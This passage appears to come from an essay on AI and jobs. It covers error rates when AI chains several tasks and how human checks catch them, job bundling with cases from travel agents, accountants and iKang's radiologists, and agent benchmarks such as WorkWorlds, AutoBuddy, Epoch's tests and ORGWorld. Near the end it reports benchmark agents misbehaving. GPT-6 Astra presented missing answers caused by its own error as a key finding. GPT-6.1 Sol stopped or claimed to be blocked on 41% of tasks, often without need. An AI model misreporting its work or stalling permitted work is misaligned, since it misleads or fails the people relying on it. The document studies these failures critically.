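wrong share of accepted outputs = 0.0744 ÷ (0.2565 + 0.0744) = 0.22

Now suppose that a person does the first two steps correctly and AI does only the third. An attempt is then bad 10% of the time:

wrong share of accepted outputs = (0.1 × 0.1) ÷ (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) = 0.01

About 22% of the chain's accepted outputs are wrong, compared with about 1% when the worker has the last step done and checked on its own. The check is equally accurate in both cases, but the chain produces far more bad outputs that it can miss.

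The comparison favors people because it ignores their mistakes. If the person got each of the two manual steps wrong 5% of the time and nobody noticed, about 11% of the outputs would be wrong. The chain's error rate is also high mainly because AI fails so often at the second step. If AI succeeded at that step 90% of the time, only 3% of the chain's accepted outputs would be wrong.

A worse check also makes the chain look cheaper, because the worker accepts an output sooner.

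| Bad outputs the final check misses | Wrong share of accepted outputs | Expected human time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 15.6 |
| A tenth | 22% | 12.1 |
| Three tenths | 47% | 8.3 |

For this reason, *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) argues against judging a chain only by the time it saves, and proposes dividing that time by the number of extra errors that get through. With a check that misses a tenth of bad outputs, the chain saves 23.3 units of time and lets through 0.214 more errors per output, so it saves 109 units per extra error. The chain is worth using only if dealing with a wrong output later takes less than 109 units, about three times as long as doing the work without a chain.

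A fixed miss rate is a simplification, since people can check for longer when they expect more errors. In Lijo's model, the best checking time grows with the logarithm of the error rate. In one example, Lijo assumes that finding an error takes five minutes on average, fixing it takes ten, and missing it wastes ten hours. A worker should then check for 12 minutes if 10% of drafts are bad and for 22 minutes if 74% are. A chain should therefore get a longer check than its last step would need alone. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that checking time could grow with the length of the chain, but reply that chaining would still save time as long as the extra checking takes less time than doing the added step separately.

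Workers will check for long enough only if they know how often the AI fails. Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer, which checked nine figures in each brief against company filings. When Lijo told it that the drafting AI made errors a tenth as often as it really did, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures. A wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs (unrelated to the 22% above), compared with none when the reviewer had the true rate. People might behave differently, but they seem unlikely to check more carefully after the same false assurance.

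*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that human inspectors miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, which narrows the gap a little. If the worker missed 30% of the rarer errors in the last step alone, 3% of its accepted outputs would be wrong instead of 1%. Workload widens the gap, because the chain needs about three checks for each output the worker accepts, and in the model of *Queue & AI* (2026), reviewers with a backlog let more medium-risk drafts through unread.

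Better AI can also make the accepted work worse for a while. Demirer and colleagues consider only the second and third steps and raise the quality of the AI. The firm first gives AI only the third step. Once AI succeeds at that step about 92% of the time, chaining both steps becomes cheapest, although AI still fails at the second step more than half the time. If the check misses a tenth of bad outputs, switching at that point raises the share of accepted outputs that are wrong from about 0.8% to about 14%. That share returns to 0.8% only when AI succeeds at the third step more than 99% of the time and at the second about 93% of the time.

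### Correlated errors and hidden faults

The cost formula also assumes that steps fail independently. If one misunderstanding spoils every step, the chain succeeds more often than the formula implies, because the failures happen in the same attempts. If the failures overlapped completely, the three-step chain would fail only when its second step does, and its cost would drop from 15.6 to 13.3.

Correlation between attempts is more harmful. A success rate of 0.3 could mean that AI always succeeds at the second step for 30% of questions and never for the other 70%. Retrying is then useless for that 70%, and a worker who kept trying would eventually accept a wrong answer to every one of them, because each check misses a tenth of bad outputs. If the worker gave up after three attempts and did the job correctly by hand, about 19% of all results would still be wrong. In *Delegation and Verification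 Under AI* (2026), workers redo a task themselves as soon as they find an error, which avoids endless retries but gives up much of the saving.

The checker may also make the same mistake as the agent. If the sales manager's request doesn't define "leaving", the agent and the data scientist may both assume the same wrong meaning. The data scientist won't catch the mistake by rereading the report, and neither will a second AI model that makes the same assumption.

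Other faults can't be seen in the final output. A report that wrongly counts trial accounts as lost customers can be as clear and consistent as a correct one. Suppose every failure at the second step is of this kind, and the check still catches 90% of the other bad outputs. The worker then accepts 87% of attempts and spends only 4.6 units of time per accepted output. Both figures are the best of any chain so far, but about 70% of the accepted outputs are wrong.

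Demirer and colleagues reason that checking a report takes a data scientist the same effort whether AI only analysed the data or also fetched them. This is true if checking means reading the report. But to discover the trial accounts, the data scientist would have to go back to the table or ask the team that owns it, which is much of the work the chain was supposed to save.

The problem may get worse when firms can also redesign jobs. In the long-run version of the theory, the worker in charge of a chain needs only the skill to check its last step, and no one needs any skill for the earlier automated steps. The firm can then save on wages as well as time by hiring someone who could not have done those steps. That person may be able to judge a report without knowing that trial accounts exist.

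### The incentive to remove checks

The firm in the three-step example could add a check after the second step. If checks are perfect, this raises the cost from 15.6 to 16.7 without improving the result, because the final check would catch every error anyway. A firm that follows the formula will therefore leave the extra check out.

The extra check is much more useful if each check misses a tenth of bad outputs. If the two checks miss errors independently and the worker starts again from the first step whenever an output fails the final check, the extra check cuts the wrong share of accepted outputs from 22% to about 4% and raises the expected time from 12.1 to 18.5. By Lijo's measure, the check is worth having if a wrong output costs more than 34 units, roughly the cost of doing the work once without a chain. Many business errors cost more than that. But the person who saves time by skipping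 a check is often not the one who later deals with the error, and a firm that tracks only staff hours won't see the loss.

The incentive grows as AI improves, because checking makes up more of the remaining human time. OpenAI announced that AI could do the professional tasks in its GDPval benchmark about 100 times faster than experts. Lijo points out that the benchmark's own paper reports a gain of 1.12 to 1.39 times for GPT-5, a model now out of date, once an expert reviews each output and redoes the failures. Even if GPT-5 had never failed, review time would have limited the gain to 3.6 times. A firm that wants a larger gain has to review less. Shahidi told Burnham that the advantage of long chains is that "you're saving on human time cost."

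A firm might have AI do the intermediate checks instead. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes a system that looks for errors in AI-generated solutions before experts see them, and limits how many valid solutions it wrongly rejects. If such a system removed half of the chain's bad outputs, including half of those the worker would miss, the wrong share would fall from 22% to 13%. This assumes the system's misses are independent of the worker's, which is hard to achieve when AI checks its own work. In *The Checking Problem* (2026), which examines AI in regulated firms, people had to review all the output of a plain AI tool but only 49% once it gave citations and stated its confidence. Having the AI also verify its own output cut this to 44%, but only that set-up exceeded the permitted error rate.

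Before removing a check, a firm needs to know how often the step fails, and it learns this by checking. In Lijo's example, checking stops being worthwhile when fewer than 0.85% of drafts are bad. To be 95% confident that the rate is that low, the firm would have to examine 352 drafts and find no bad ones. Once it removes the check, it no longer collects this evidence and may not notice if a new model or an unfamiliar kind of case raises the failure rate.

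## When tasks can be separated from a job and when they cannot

When AI takes over part of the data scientist's job, the firm has to decide who does the rest. *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) argues that the effect on employment depends on both which tasks AI can do and how much it costs to separate the tasks. The paper calls a job a weak bundle if a firm can split tasks off cheaply, and a strong bundle if it can't.

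### What it costs to split a job

In their model, a job has two tasks, and AI can do one of them. The firm can keep both tasks in the worker's job and have AI assist with that one. Or it can have AI do that task alone, which leaves the worker with only the other.

Suppose a data scientist spends six hours on an analysis and four hours advising the sales manager about it. With AI assistance, the analysis takes three hours, so the whole job takes seven. If AI does the analysis alone, the data scientist spends four hours on the advice, plus however long it takes to find out what the AI did and why. The firm should split the job if this catching up takes less than three hours and keep it whole if it takes more. If catching up takes five hours, for example, the split job takes nine.

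Better AI does not always make splitting more worthwhile. If AI assistance cut the analysis to one hour, splitting would save time only if the data scientist could catch up in less than an hour.

Garicano and colleagues find that in a weak bundle, AI narrows the job and replaces labour if customers don't buy much more when the price falls. In a strong bundle, AI improves the work but a person still does the job, which protects employment and the worker's share of the revenue. Even so, a firm may need fewer people in that job. In the example, the assisted data scientist needs seven hours instead of ten, so a firm with a fixed number of projects needs 30% less of data scientists' time even though no task has left the job.

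*The task is not the job*, an essay in Garicano's newsletter Silicon Continent, gives three reasons why a bundle may be strong. One is that demand is unpredictable. A customer may call about a bug but actually have a much more serious problem with their account, so the firm can't tell in advance which calls to give to AI. Wu visited a customer service firm in Hangzhou that had used a specialised AI model for two years. It still needed people to work out what customers were not saying outright, and to avoid exchanges that end up on social media. A senior manager said that separating these tasks from routine ones would require "frequent switches between the AI and human modes".

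Another reason is the production spillovers Trammell describes, where what a worker learns from one task helps with neighbouring tasks. The Atlantic's *Three Ways to Think About AI and Jobs* gives the example of a trial lawyer. AI could read the case law and draft the opening argument, but a lawyer who had not done that work would struggle to cross-examine a witness or answer an unexpected question from the judge. A recruiter, by contrast, can interview candidates well without reading every rejected résumé.

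The last reason is that people can't always tell from an output who contributed what. If a person signs a document that AI drafted and the document turns out to be wrong, it may be hard to tell which of them caused the problem. A firm may then prefer to make one person responsible for the whole document. This reason could be weaker for AI agents, since software can record their every action, which is rarely possible with a human colleague.

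### Standard interfaces and context

Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, asks why firms group tasks into particular jobs. In the paper's model, a job's wage depends on its most expert task, so a firm that adds easier tasks pays expert rates for them. Splitting the tasks between workers avoids this, but the next worker must then reconstruct what the previous one did.

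Suppose a data scientist earns $100 an hour, a clerk earns $40, and either would take three hours to clean a data table. The cleaning costs $300 if the data scientist does it and $120 if the clerk does. If the data scientist then needs an hour to understand the clerk's changes, splitting the work costs $220 in total, which saves $80. If it takes two hours, splitting costs $320, and the firm does better to leave the cleaning in the data scientist's job.

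Automation can move this boundary in either direction. Gans finds that a job splits if the machine has standardised interfaces. For example, cleaning software might deliver every table in an agreed format, so that anyone could use it without asking how it was made. But if operating the machine requires context that a particular worker has, that worker's job widens. Somebody might have to specify which accounts are trial accounts before the software can clean the data. Gans derives this widening for jobs in the middle of the range of expertise, and only while the number of separate jobs stays the same.

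AI can also change how tasks are divided into jobs without automating any of them. A tool that explained the clerk's changes clearly might cut the data scientist's catching up from two hours to one. Splitting the work between them would then take an hour less, although the clerk would still do all the cleaning.

Gans notes that bundling can protect a top job while eliminating the less expert role that used to include the automated task. For example, if the data scientist takes over the cleaning by running the software, the clerk may have nothing left to do. A study of the top job alone would miss this loss.

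Demirer and colleagues also find that AI could make jobs broader or narrower, and they do not predict which. In their theory, broad jobs cost more because workers need more skills, while narrow jobs leave workers waiting during hand-offs. AI favours broad jobs by reducing the skill they require, but it can also favour narrow jobs by making waiting workers cheaper.

### Travel agents and accountants

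Travel agents are a common example of a weak bundle. Online booking took over flight searches, hotel comparisons and ticketing. Silicon Continent reports figures from Ernie Tedeschi of Stripe Economics showing that employment of travel agents is now more than 60% below its dot-com peak. But average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87% of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99% in 2025. Garicano's explanation is that online booking took over the weak part of the job and left the strong part, so the remaining agents moved upmarket and started charging fees to plan trips.

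But average earnings could have risen this much even if no agent's relative pay had changed. Suppose that in 2000 six out of ten agents earned 79% of the private-sector average and the other four earned 99%, for an overall average of 87%. If the six left, the average would rise to 99%. To tell this apart from Garicano's explanation, we would need to follow the same people over time, including those who left.

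In an earlier abstract of the bundling paper, Gans argues that studies of AI's effect on wages can get even the direction wrong if they hold a job's tasks fixed. After a job is redesigned, firms may pay mainly for a skill that had no influence on the old wage, such as a travel agent's contacts at luxury hotels.

Accountants and bookkeeping clerks make a closer comparison, since both work with financial records. In 2013, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne put the probability of automation for accountants and auditors at 94%. O*NET's *National Employment Trends* lists 1,579,800 accountants and auditors in 2024 and projects 1,652,600 in 2034, an increase of 5%. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks* lists 1,532,400 clerks in 2025 and projects a loss of 85,600 jobs, or 6%, by 2035. Over the same decade, the Bureau's *Employment Projections* (2026) projects that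 total US employment will grow by 3.5%.

Garicano regards recording transactions as a weak bundle and the accountant's job as a strong one, because an accountant also applies tax law to a particular client and signs the audit. The official figures fit this view, but the growth and decline they show are forecasts. The two occupations also require different expertise and serve different demand, so we can't attribute the gap between their forecasts to bundling alone.

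### Why radiologists are a disputed example

In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training as radiologists because AI would read scans better within five years. AI did improve quickly at the narrow task of reading scans. Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* describes a 2017 model that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. Yet the number of US radiologists has risen by 17% since 2016, The Atlantic reports, and their average salary has risen from about $350,000 to $570,000, before adjusting for inflation.

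Survivorship bias is less of a worry with radiologists than with travel agents, because the occupation grew. Garicano's explanation is again that the job is a bundle of tasks. In *Luis Garicano on the Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, an interview with Mounk, he said that radiologists spend only about 30% of their time looking at scans and the rest on work such as talking to patients and consulting surgeons.

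Ben West (2025) argues instead, in *Radiology Automation Does Not Generalize to Other Jobs*, that the rules protect radiologists. In a random sample of ten AI radiology products, West found none that patients could legally use by themselves. Only one had a billing code, and providers could charge for it only alongside human labour. Some malpractice insurers also exclude harm caused by AI. One reader objected that the law may be strict partly because the AI isn't yet good enough. Even so, if the law reserves a job for people, we can learn little from it about how hard its tasks are to separate.

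A case from China suggests that tasks can be quite easy to separate from a job. *AI Didn't Replace the Radiologist. It Replaced the Junior One* (Gong, Li and Liu, 2026) studies iKang, which carries out annual health checks, mostly for employers. Jin Li also co-developed the weak-bundle theory. iKang had about 400 radiologists, usually two at each of its more than 150 branches. It began testing AI in 2021 and by 2025 used it everywhere. The AI now marks suspicious areas on each scan, and a radiologist, usually in one of 16 regional centres, reads the whole scan and makes the final judgement.

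iKang now has 160 radiologists, 60% fewer than before. They read about 8 million images a year, or 50,000 each, compared with about 20,000 each under the old system. The company estimates that AI halved the reading time, which alone would have let it cut the number of radiologists to about 200. The further reduction presumably came from reorganisation. The regional centres can share out the work of many branches, and iKang kept mainly experienced radiologists and paid them bonuses for extra readings.

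iKang reports fewer missed diagnoses and about half as many customer complaints, though from a small base. These are the company's own figures, and there is no comparison group. The AI also isn't an agent, since it only marks images.

The theory can explain the difference between iKang and a hospital such as the Mayo Clinic, which increased its radiology staff by 55% over a decade. iKang's radiologists worked alone and did little except read scans, and a general physician combined their findings with the rest of the patient's results, so their job was already close to a single task. Scans are also easy to send between cities, and the number of scans depends on how many employees have a check-up, so faster reading doesn't create much more work.

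The strength of a bundle therefore depends on the firm as well as the occupation, which creates a risk of circular reasoning. If economists call radiology a strong bundle where radiologists keep their jobs and a weak one where they lose them, the theory can't predict anything. To make predictions, they would have to measure the cost of separating the tasks before the firm adopts AI.

The iKang case also shows that a firm can cut most of its radiologists without fully automating the reading of scans, since iKang kept only two in five. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026), which models automation with computer vision, finds that partial automation is often the cheapest arrangement even in the long run, because the last gains in accuracy cost far more than the earlier ones. Partial automation would keep people involved, though perhaps far fewer than before.

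### How glue work can disappear

The argument for strong bundles assumes that somebody still needs the glue work. A firm can sometimes redesign a service so that nobody does.

Garicano told Mounk that when his dishwasher broke, he sent ChatGPT a photograph and followed its advice to remove a stuck part. A repair company would have had to book a visit, find the house, diagnose the fault and send a bill. AI did only the diagnosis, but this made the other tasks unnecessary. If we had asked whether AI could do each of the repairer's tasks, travelling to the house would have looked like a serious obstacle.

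Self-service can replace people even in unpredictable jobs. Coy reports in *May Your Job Be Messy* that Garicano accepts that a kiosk may replace a receptionist, even though every visitor wants something different. Garicano thinks unpredictability protects a job only if the work is also intellectually difficult. The kiosk doesn't need to match the receptionist at everything, as long as visitors can manage with what it offers.

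Elevator operators drove the car, opened the doors and told visitors where to go. Buttons, automatic doors and signs took over these tasks and made the operator unnecessary, though no single machine could do the whole job. The economist James Bessen found that, of the 271 detailed occupations in the 1950 US census, elevator operator was the only one that automation had largely eliminated by 2010.

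Bessen's finding is often reassuring, since only one occupation out of 271 disappeared in this way over sixty years. But an occupation counts as surviving however small it becomes. By that measure, travel agents have survived, and so have iKang's radiologists. The finding also comes from a period when machines could take over far less office work than they can now.

AI could also reduce the need for glue work by making context easier to share. When one person hands work to another, much of what the first person knows gets lost. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) points out that copies of the same AI model can pass on their complete working state, including whole codebases and intermediate results. The data scientist in the earlier example needed hours to catch up on an analysis. A second AI might need almost no time, so the firm could split the analysis from the advice and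 give both to AI.

Much coordination exists only because several people do the work. Imas and colleagues illustrate this with coders, writers and coordinators. They give each worker a coordination score and derive the firm size that produces the most per worker:

best size = 1.75 ÷ (1 − average coordination) − 1

Coders and writers score 0.75 for coordination, so the best firm size is six people. Coordinators are poor at both coding and writing but score 0.97 for coordination. Adding one to a team of six raises the average coordination score to 0.78 and the best firm size to seven. A coordinator who would produce 0.70 alone can earn 2.41 in such a firm, despite coming last in every test of individual tasks.

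This example shows why glue work can be valuable even when no task list includes it, and how that value could disappear. At an average score of 0.99, the best size would be 174 workers, and above 1 there would be no limit, because each additional worker would make the others more productive. A firm of AI copies at that level would have little use for a human coordinator. The numbers come from a deliberately simple example, and the authors stress that their scenarios are not forecasts.

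They acknowledge that current AI is still fairly poor at coordinating. They also find that a team of complementary human specialists can outperform AI that is better than the average person at each task. In their example, pairing coders with writers raises the team's competence from 1.8 to 5 without changing anyone's skills.

Sharing everything may also be impossible when people have reasons to keep information to themselves. Serôdio argues in *Even superhuman AI may not replace jobs* that greater intelligence doesn't let a firm see how hard its employees are trying, or let employees see whether the firm will keep its promises. If the team that owns the customer data doesn't want other departments to see how messy it is, a better AI model may still not get access to the data. This objection is strongest where people remain on both sides of a hand-off between departments. A firm that replaced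 both departments with copies of one model would have fewer such conflicts, though it would still have them with customers and suppliers.

Redesign also takes time. Serôdio notes that electrification took about forty years to raise productivity noticeably, because owners had to redesign their factories around it. The delay could be much shorter with AI, because reorganising software and office work doesn't require a new building, and a new firm can start with the new design.

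### What employers have done so far

Few firms have published before-and-after figures as detailed as iKang's. A brief from SIEPR, Stanford University's economic policy institute, reports doubts about companies' claims that AI caused their layoffs, since some wanted to free up cash for AI investment or had overhired during the pandemic. Human resources executives see clearer effects in merged roles and vacancies that are never advertised, both of which layoff counts would miss.

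Evidence on restored jobs is especially thin. Garicano told Mounk that firms had let some customer service staff go and rehired some to do different jobs, with no large change in the official statistics. If so, this looks more like the redrawing of boundaries that Gans describes than a return to the old jobs. The Hangzhou firm kept people because switching between them and the AI was too expensive, but that could change as fewer switches are needed.

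Freelance work offers more data because clients choose which tasks to combine each time they post a job. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), a report by OpenAI and the freelance platform Upwork, compares what people do in ChatGPT with what clients hire freelancers to do. From the first half of 2023 to the first half of 2025, postings for content writing fell more than twice as fast as postings overall. In 43 of 63 categories of work, the change was consistent with people replacing freelancers with ChatGPT, meaning that the category was common in ChatGPT and lost share on Upwork, or was uncommon in ChatGPT and gained share. The other 20 categories moved the opposite way.

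Postings that involved AI asked for slightly more tasks than others, and for combinations that clients had rarely requested before generative AI. Their fixed budgets were about 52% higher than those of other postings in the same category and month. This suggests that some clients now want one person to deliver a broader project. But the comparison can't show that AI made projects broader, because clients who want AI built into a product may have already planned a bigger project.

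Chinese job advertisements hint at the same trend. *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (2026), which draws on 750 million of them, finds that technical duties increasingly appear alongside coordination, documentation and compliance. If firms were designing coordination out of jobs, advertisements might mention it less often. But the paper cautions that such phrases are among the most formulaic in job advertisements, and that its results are "not evidence of job redesign".

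Most of these data also describe older AI. Chin and colleagues treat 2023 to 2025 as an early phase, before agents were widely used. Brookings calls findings from current labour market data "necessarily weak signals about the future". This applies to both reassuring and alarming findings.

### Observations that would favour each side

The case for strong bundles would be much more convincing if researchers measured separation costs in advance and found that they predicted which jobs survived. They could record how long a worker needs to catch up on a task that AI has done, and how often a routine case turns into a difficult one. If the theory is right, firms that split jobs with high separation costs should see quality fall or put the tasks back together. Pay should also rise for individual workers who stay, not only on average. For radiologists, the clearest test would be a country that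 allowed AI to read scans alone and paid for those readings. If hospitals there kept hiring radiologists, the bundle would explain the demand for them better than the law does.

Cases like iKang's in which the original job was broad would support the redesign explanation. An example would be a hospital where radiologists used to spend most of their day with patients and surgeons, and which then handled the same cases equally well with far fewer radiologists. Researchers would have to check that the glue work had gone, because customers might be doing it themselves, as Garicano did with his dishwasher, or it might have moved to a department the study doesn't cover.

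Existing firms may not show early signs of job losses from AI. In the model of Imas and colleagues, employment falls gradually when AI displaces workers inside firms that mix people and AI, but it can fall suddenly when firms made up mostly of AI outcompete firms made up of people. Until then, employment at established companies could look stable. Better early evidence would be whether new firms need fewer people to serve the same number of customers, and how quickly customers switch to them.

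## How agents perform on whole workdays compared with single tasks

Researchers can measure how hard a task is to separate from a job by giving an AI agent the task twice, once with only the files it needs and once with everything an employee would have to search through. Most benchmarks include only the first version, which is easier. OpenAI's GDPval, for example, gives the agent a written request and any files it needs, and experts judge the document it returns. Before the agent starts, somebody has already noticed that the work needs doing and picked out the right files.

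### Prepared tasks

*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compares GDPval with two other tests. APEX-Agents covers investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. The Remote Labor Index consists of real projects that freelancers completed on Upwork, such as animating a set of earbuds or arranging a song for specified instruments. The scores below are from February 2026, so they describe models that are now well out of date.

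| Benchmark | Information the agent receives | Average human time | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Only what it needs | 7 hours | 74% |
| APEX-Agents | Much more than it needs | 2 hours | 30% |
| Remote Labor Index | Only what it needs | 29 hours | 4% |

We can't tell how much of the 44-point gap between GDPval and APEX-Agents comes from messy files, because the benchmarks differ in other ways too. In GDPval, people compare the AI's work with a professional's, while in APEX-Agents, an AI model checks the work against a list of facts. APEX-Agents' creators also deliberately made its tasks hard for AI. Tidy instructions don't guarantee a high score either. The Remote Labor Index gives agents instructions as tidy as GDPval's and also has people compare the results with a professional's work, but its best score was far lower. Its projects take longer, and most call for images, video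 or 3D models, which the agents often had to make without standard programs such as Photoshop.

Scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen since its release, when the best agent matched or beat the freelancer on 2.5% of projects. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 did so on 15.8%, compared with 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Some of the rise may come from better software around the models. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.1 and 5.2, so the current figure could be higher. The 30% score on APEX-Agents is from Claude Opus 4.6, which is older than any of the models named here.

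None of the three benchmarks lets the agent ask the client a question or requires it to know a company's policies. Brand and Burnham therefore think even very high scores would mainly lead professionals to delegate more of their work and check it, and would not show that AI could do whole jobs.

### The same task with all of an employee's files

In *WorkWorlds*, Hua and Lian (2026) changed the files and kept everything else the same. They rewrote a pharmaceutical company's donated historical records to remove identifying details, then rebuilt the company's file system as six of its employees would have seen it on a particular date. Two experts with over ten years of experience in the industry turned eight real events into tasks, such as auditing a supplier's change and assessing a product's shelf life. The tasks had 72 grading criteria in total.

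Each expert also chose the files that an agent would need for each task, as the designer of an ordinary benchmark would. They typically chose nine, while the employees could see hundreds (775 in two of the six positions). Three AI models (Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol) each did every task four times with the files an expert had chosen and four times with everything the employee could see, for a total of 192 runs.

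| | Files chosen by experts | Everything the employee could see |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria passed | 76.7% | 68.0% |
| Criteria for which the agent read the necessary evidence | 90.4% | 72.8% |
| Passed after reading the evidence | 82.7% | 84.2% |
| Passed without reading it | 22% | 23% |
| Files and records read per run | 15.2 | 28.6 |

The extra files could have lowered the score in two ways. An agent might never find the right document, or it might find the document and then get confused by all the other material. The third row of the table suggests that confusion was not the problem, since agents that had read the evidence did about equally well in both conditions. We can also estimate how the agents would have done with all the files if they had found the evidence as often as they did with the experts' selection:

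(0.904 × 0.842) + (0.096 × 0.232) = 0.784

This is slightly higher than their score with the selected files, so the difference in finding evidence is large enough to explain the whole gap.

The success rates after finding the evidence are nearly equal, but they cover different criteria, which makes the comparison less conclusive. Agents searching through hundreds of files probably found the evidence mostly for the easier criteria. With nine files, they also found it for some of the harder ones, which would lower the 82.7% figure. The comparison could therefore understate the harm from clutter, and Hua and Lian treat it as descriptive only.

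Finding context was only part of the problem. Failure to read the evidence caused 63 of the 200 failures when agents had the experts' files, and 175 of the 275 when they had all the files. It became the main cause of failure, but in both conditions the agents also failed about a sixth of the criteria for which they had everything they needed.

The chosen files probably raise scores, but with only eight tasks, the size of the effect is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in scores runs from 1.0 to 15.6 percentage points, and Hua and Lian warn that the interval may be unreliable with so few tasks. The files helped in seven of the eight tasks. If they made no difference and each task were equally likely to go either way, at least seven of the eight would still go the same way about 7% of the time. The effect on finding evidence is clearer, with an interval of 10.3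 to 24.3 points. But all eight tasks come from one company in an industry with unusually many long documents, so the effect could be much smaller elsewhere, such as in a marketing agency.

In the task that had the opposite result, defending a validation, agents scored 13 points lower with the experts' files, although they found the listed evidence equally often. Hua and Lian suspect that the experts had left out related records that helped to make sense of the evidence. In another task, one expert forgot a document that all 14 criteria depended on and had to add it before the runs began. Even when both experts' selections were sufficient, switching from one to the other changed the pass rate by 6.6 points on average. Choosing the context for a task seems to take skill, and in most benchmarks people do it before the agent starts.

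Leaving this work out also changes how models compare. Opus 5 led Grok 4.6 by 14.2 points when both had to search through everything, but by 7.7 points when both had the experts' files. A firm that chose between them using prepared tasks would underestimate the difference. Both models now have newer versions, so the gap may no longer hold.

*WorkWorlds* isolates only one part of glue work, which is finding context that somebody has written down. The files did not change during a run, and the agents had no colleagues to ask. If the data scientist's company had never recorded that its customer table included trial accounts, an agent would have missed this in both conditions.

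### Noticing work that nobody has assigned

The agents in *WorkWorlds* were told what to produce. *AutoBuddy* (Chen, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent can work this out for itself. It simulated six months in a company and gave the agent one employee's emails, chats, calendar, documents and business records as they stood on a given day. The agent had to list what the employee still owed other people, and then do that work. The test has 120 such tasks across 44 employees.

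The overall score counts a missed task as zero, so it is roughly the share of tasks the agent finds multiplied by its average score on those tasks. Three of the 17 models show how differently agents can fail:

| Model | Share of tasks found | Score on tasks found | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.947 | 0.739 | 0.698 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.989 | 0.548 | 0.541 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.503 | 0.471 | 0.234 |

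If Haiku 4.5, the oldest and weakest of the 17 models, had found every task and done the ones it missed as well as the ones it found, its score would have doubled to about 0.47. The same change would have raised the score of Opus 5.5, the top scorer, only from 0.70 to 0.74. Noticing what needed to be done used to be a serious obstacle, but the best models have largely overcome it, at least in this setting. This supports the view that glue work shrinks as models improve.

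However, the setup was fairly favorable to the agents. Each task had a request somewhere in the employee's records, and Chen and colleagues made sure every request included the details that determined the right answer, such as who should receive a report. The sales manager's question about customers who leave would have failed that check because it doesn't define "leaving."

The overall score also does not account for unnecessary work. Across all runs, the agents listed 1,663 tasks that the employee did not need to do. In 60% of these cases somebody had already dealt with the request, and in 28% it was meant for a colleague. Of the finished requests that Grok 4.7 listed, it treated 88% as still open, but it came fourth overall because the agents then carried out only the genuine tasks. In a real company, reopening finished requests could mean paying an invoice twice.

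The five highest-scoring models lost credit mostly while doing the tasks. They did worst in business systems such as finance and customer support, where they had to change exactly the records a policy called for. They earned 0.45 to 0.56 per task in those systems, compared with 0.67 to 0.75 for writing documents and messages. Some of these failures are hard to classify as either task or glue work. In one case, Opus 5.5 shared a document with one colleague but not with the three external contacts who were supposed to get it.

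GPT-6.1 Sol found nearly everything but stopped to ask a question, or said it was blocked, on 41% of the tasks it attempted. The question was often unnecessary, as when it treated two same-day requests about the same account as conflicting. In this test, asking a question ends the attempt, whereas a real colleague might answer in a minute, so the score probably understates how useful a cautious agent would be to someone available to reply.

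### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

In the simulations described so far, researchers had to decide what counted as good work in other people's jobs. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, tested models on work that its own staff do. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October version of the test. Six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and the design of research projects. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background information as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, without human help.

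Epoch graded the results against the standards it applies to employees, so a score of 100% would mean it could hand the task over to an agent. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place with an average of 65%. This doesn't mean they could do 65% of the work, because the points they earned may have been the easier ones. If an employee had submitted the outputs, Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one.

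The models did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work. For instance, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what those models could do. Like the trial accounts, this mistake would be hard to spot in the finished report. Fable 5.1's design problem was easier to see. It produced a cluttered graphic despite having many examples of Epoch's style, while a human designer made a simple one.

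Epoch had also dropped a basic charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 now makes an acceptable chart at the first attempt most of the time. Epoch has partly automated this step in its own daily work. Removing tasks that AI can do keeps the test informative, but the average score can then stay the same while the models take over more of the job. If all tasks counted equally, keeping the charting task would have raised the average by at most about three points, but the effect could become much larger over several years of dropping tasks.

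In November, Epoch tested six models again, including two newer ones. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they score almost the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to recycle existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

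The 17-point difference between two models with nearly equal benchmark results is good evidence that ordinary benchmarks miss something that matters at work. It is weaker evidence that they miss glue work, because a model that settles for its first idea would do so even with every file it needed and no colleagues to coordinate with. Most of the faults Epoch describes are failures of judgement within a task, so they can make an agent unfit for a job before any hand-off takes place.

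### Simulated workdays

*ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) comes closest to testing a whole job. The benchmark simulates 56 companies, each for one nine-hour workday. The agent has nine business systems, a company handbook and 15 simulated colleagues. It has to deal with routine work and new events while keeping a project going across several departments. Only colleagues can do some parts of the project, so the agent has to request those parts in time and carry on with other duties while it waits.

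A workday counts as solved only if the agent completes every required duty and does nothing prohibited. Claude Fable 5.2 solved 39 of the 56 workdays (69.6%), and Gemini 4 Carbon solved 55.4%. Of the 18 models tested, 13 solved fewer than 20%. With only 56 workdays, the margin of error on the best score is about 12 percentage points either way.

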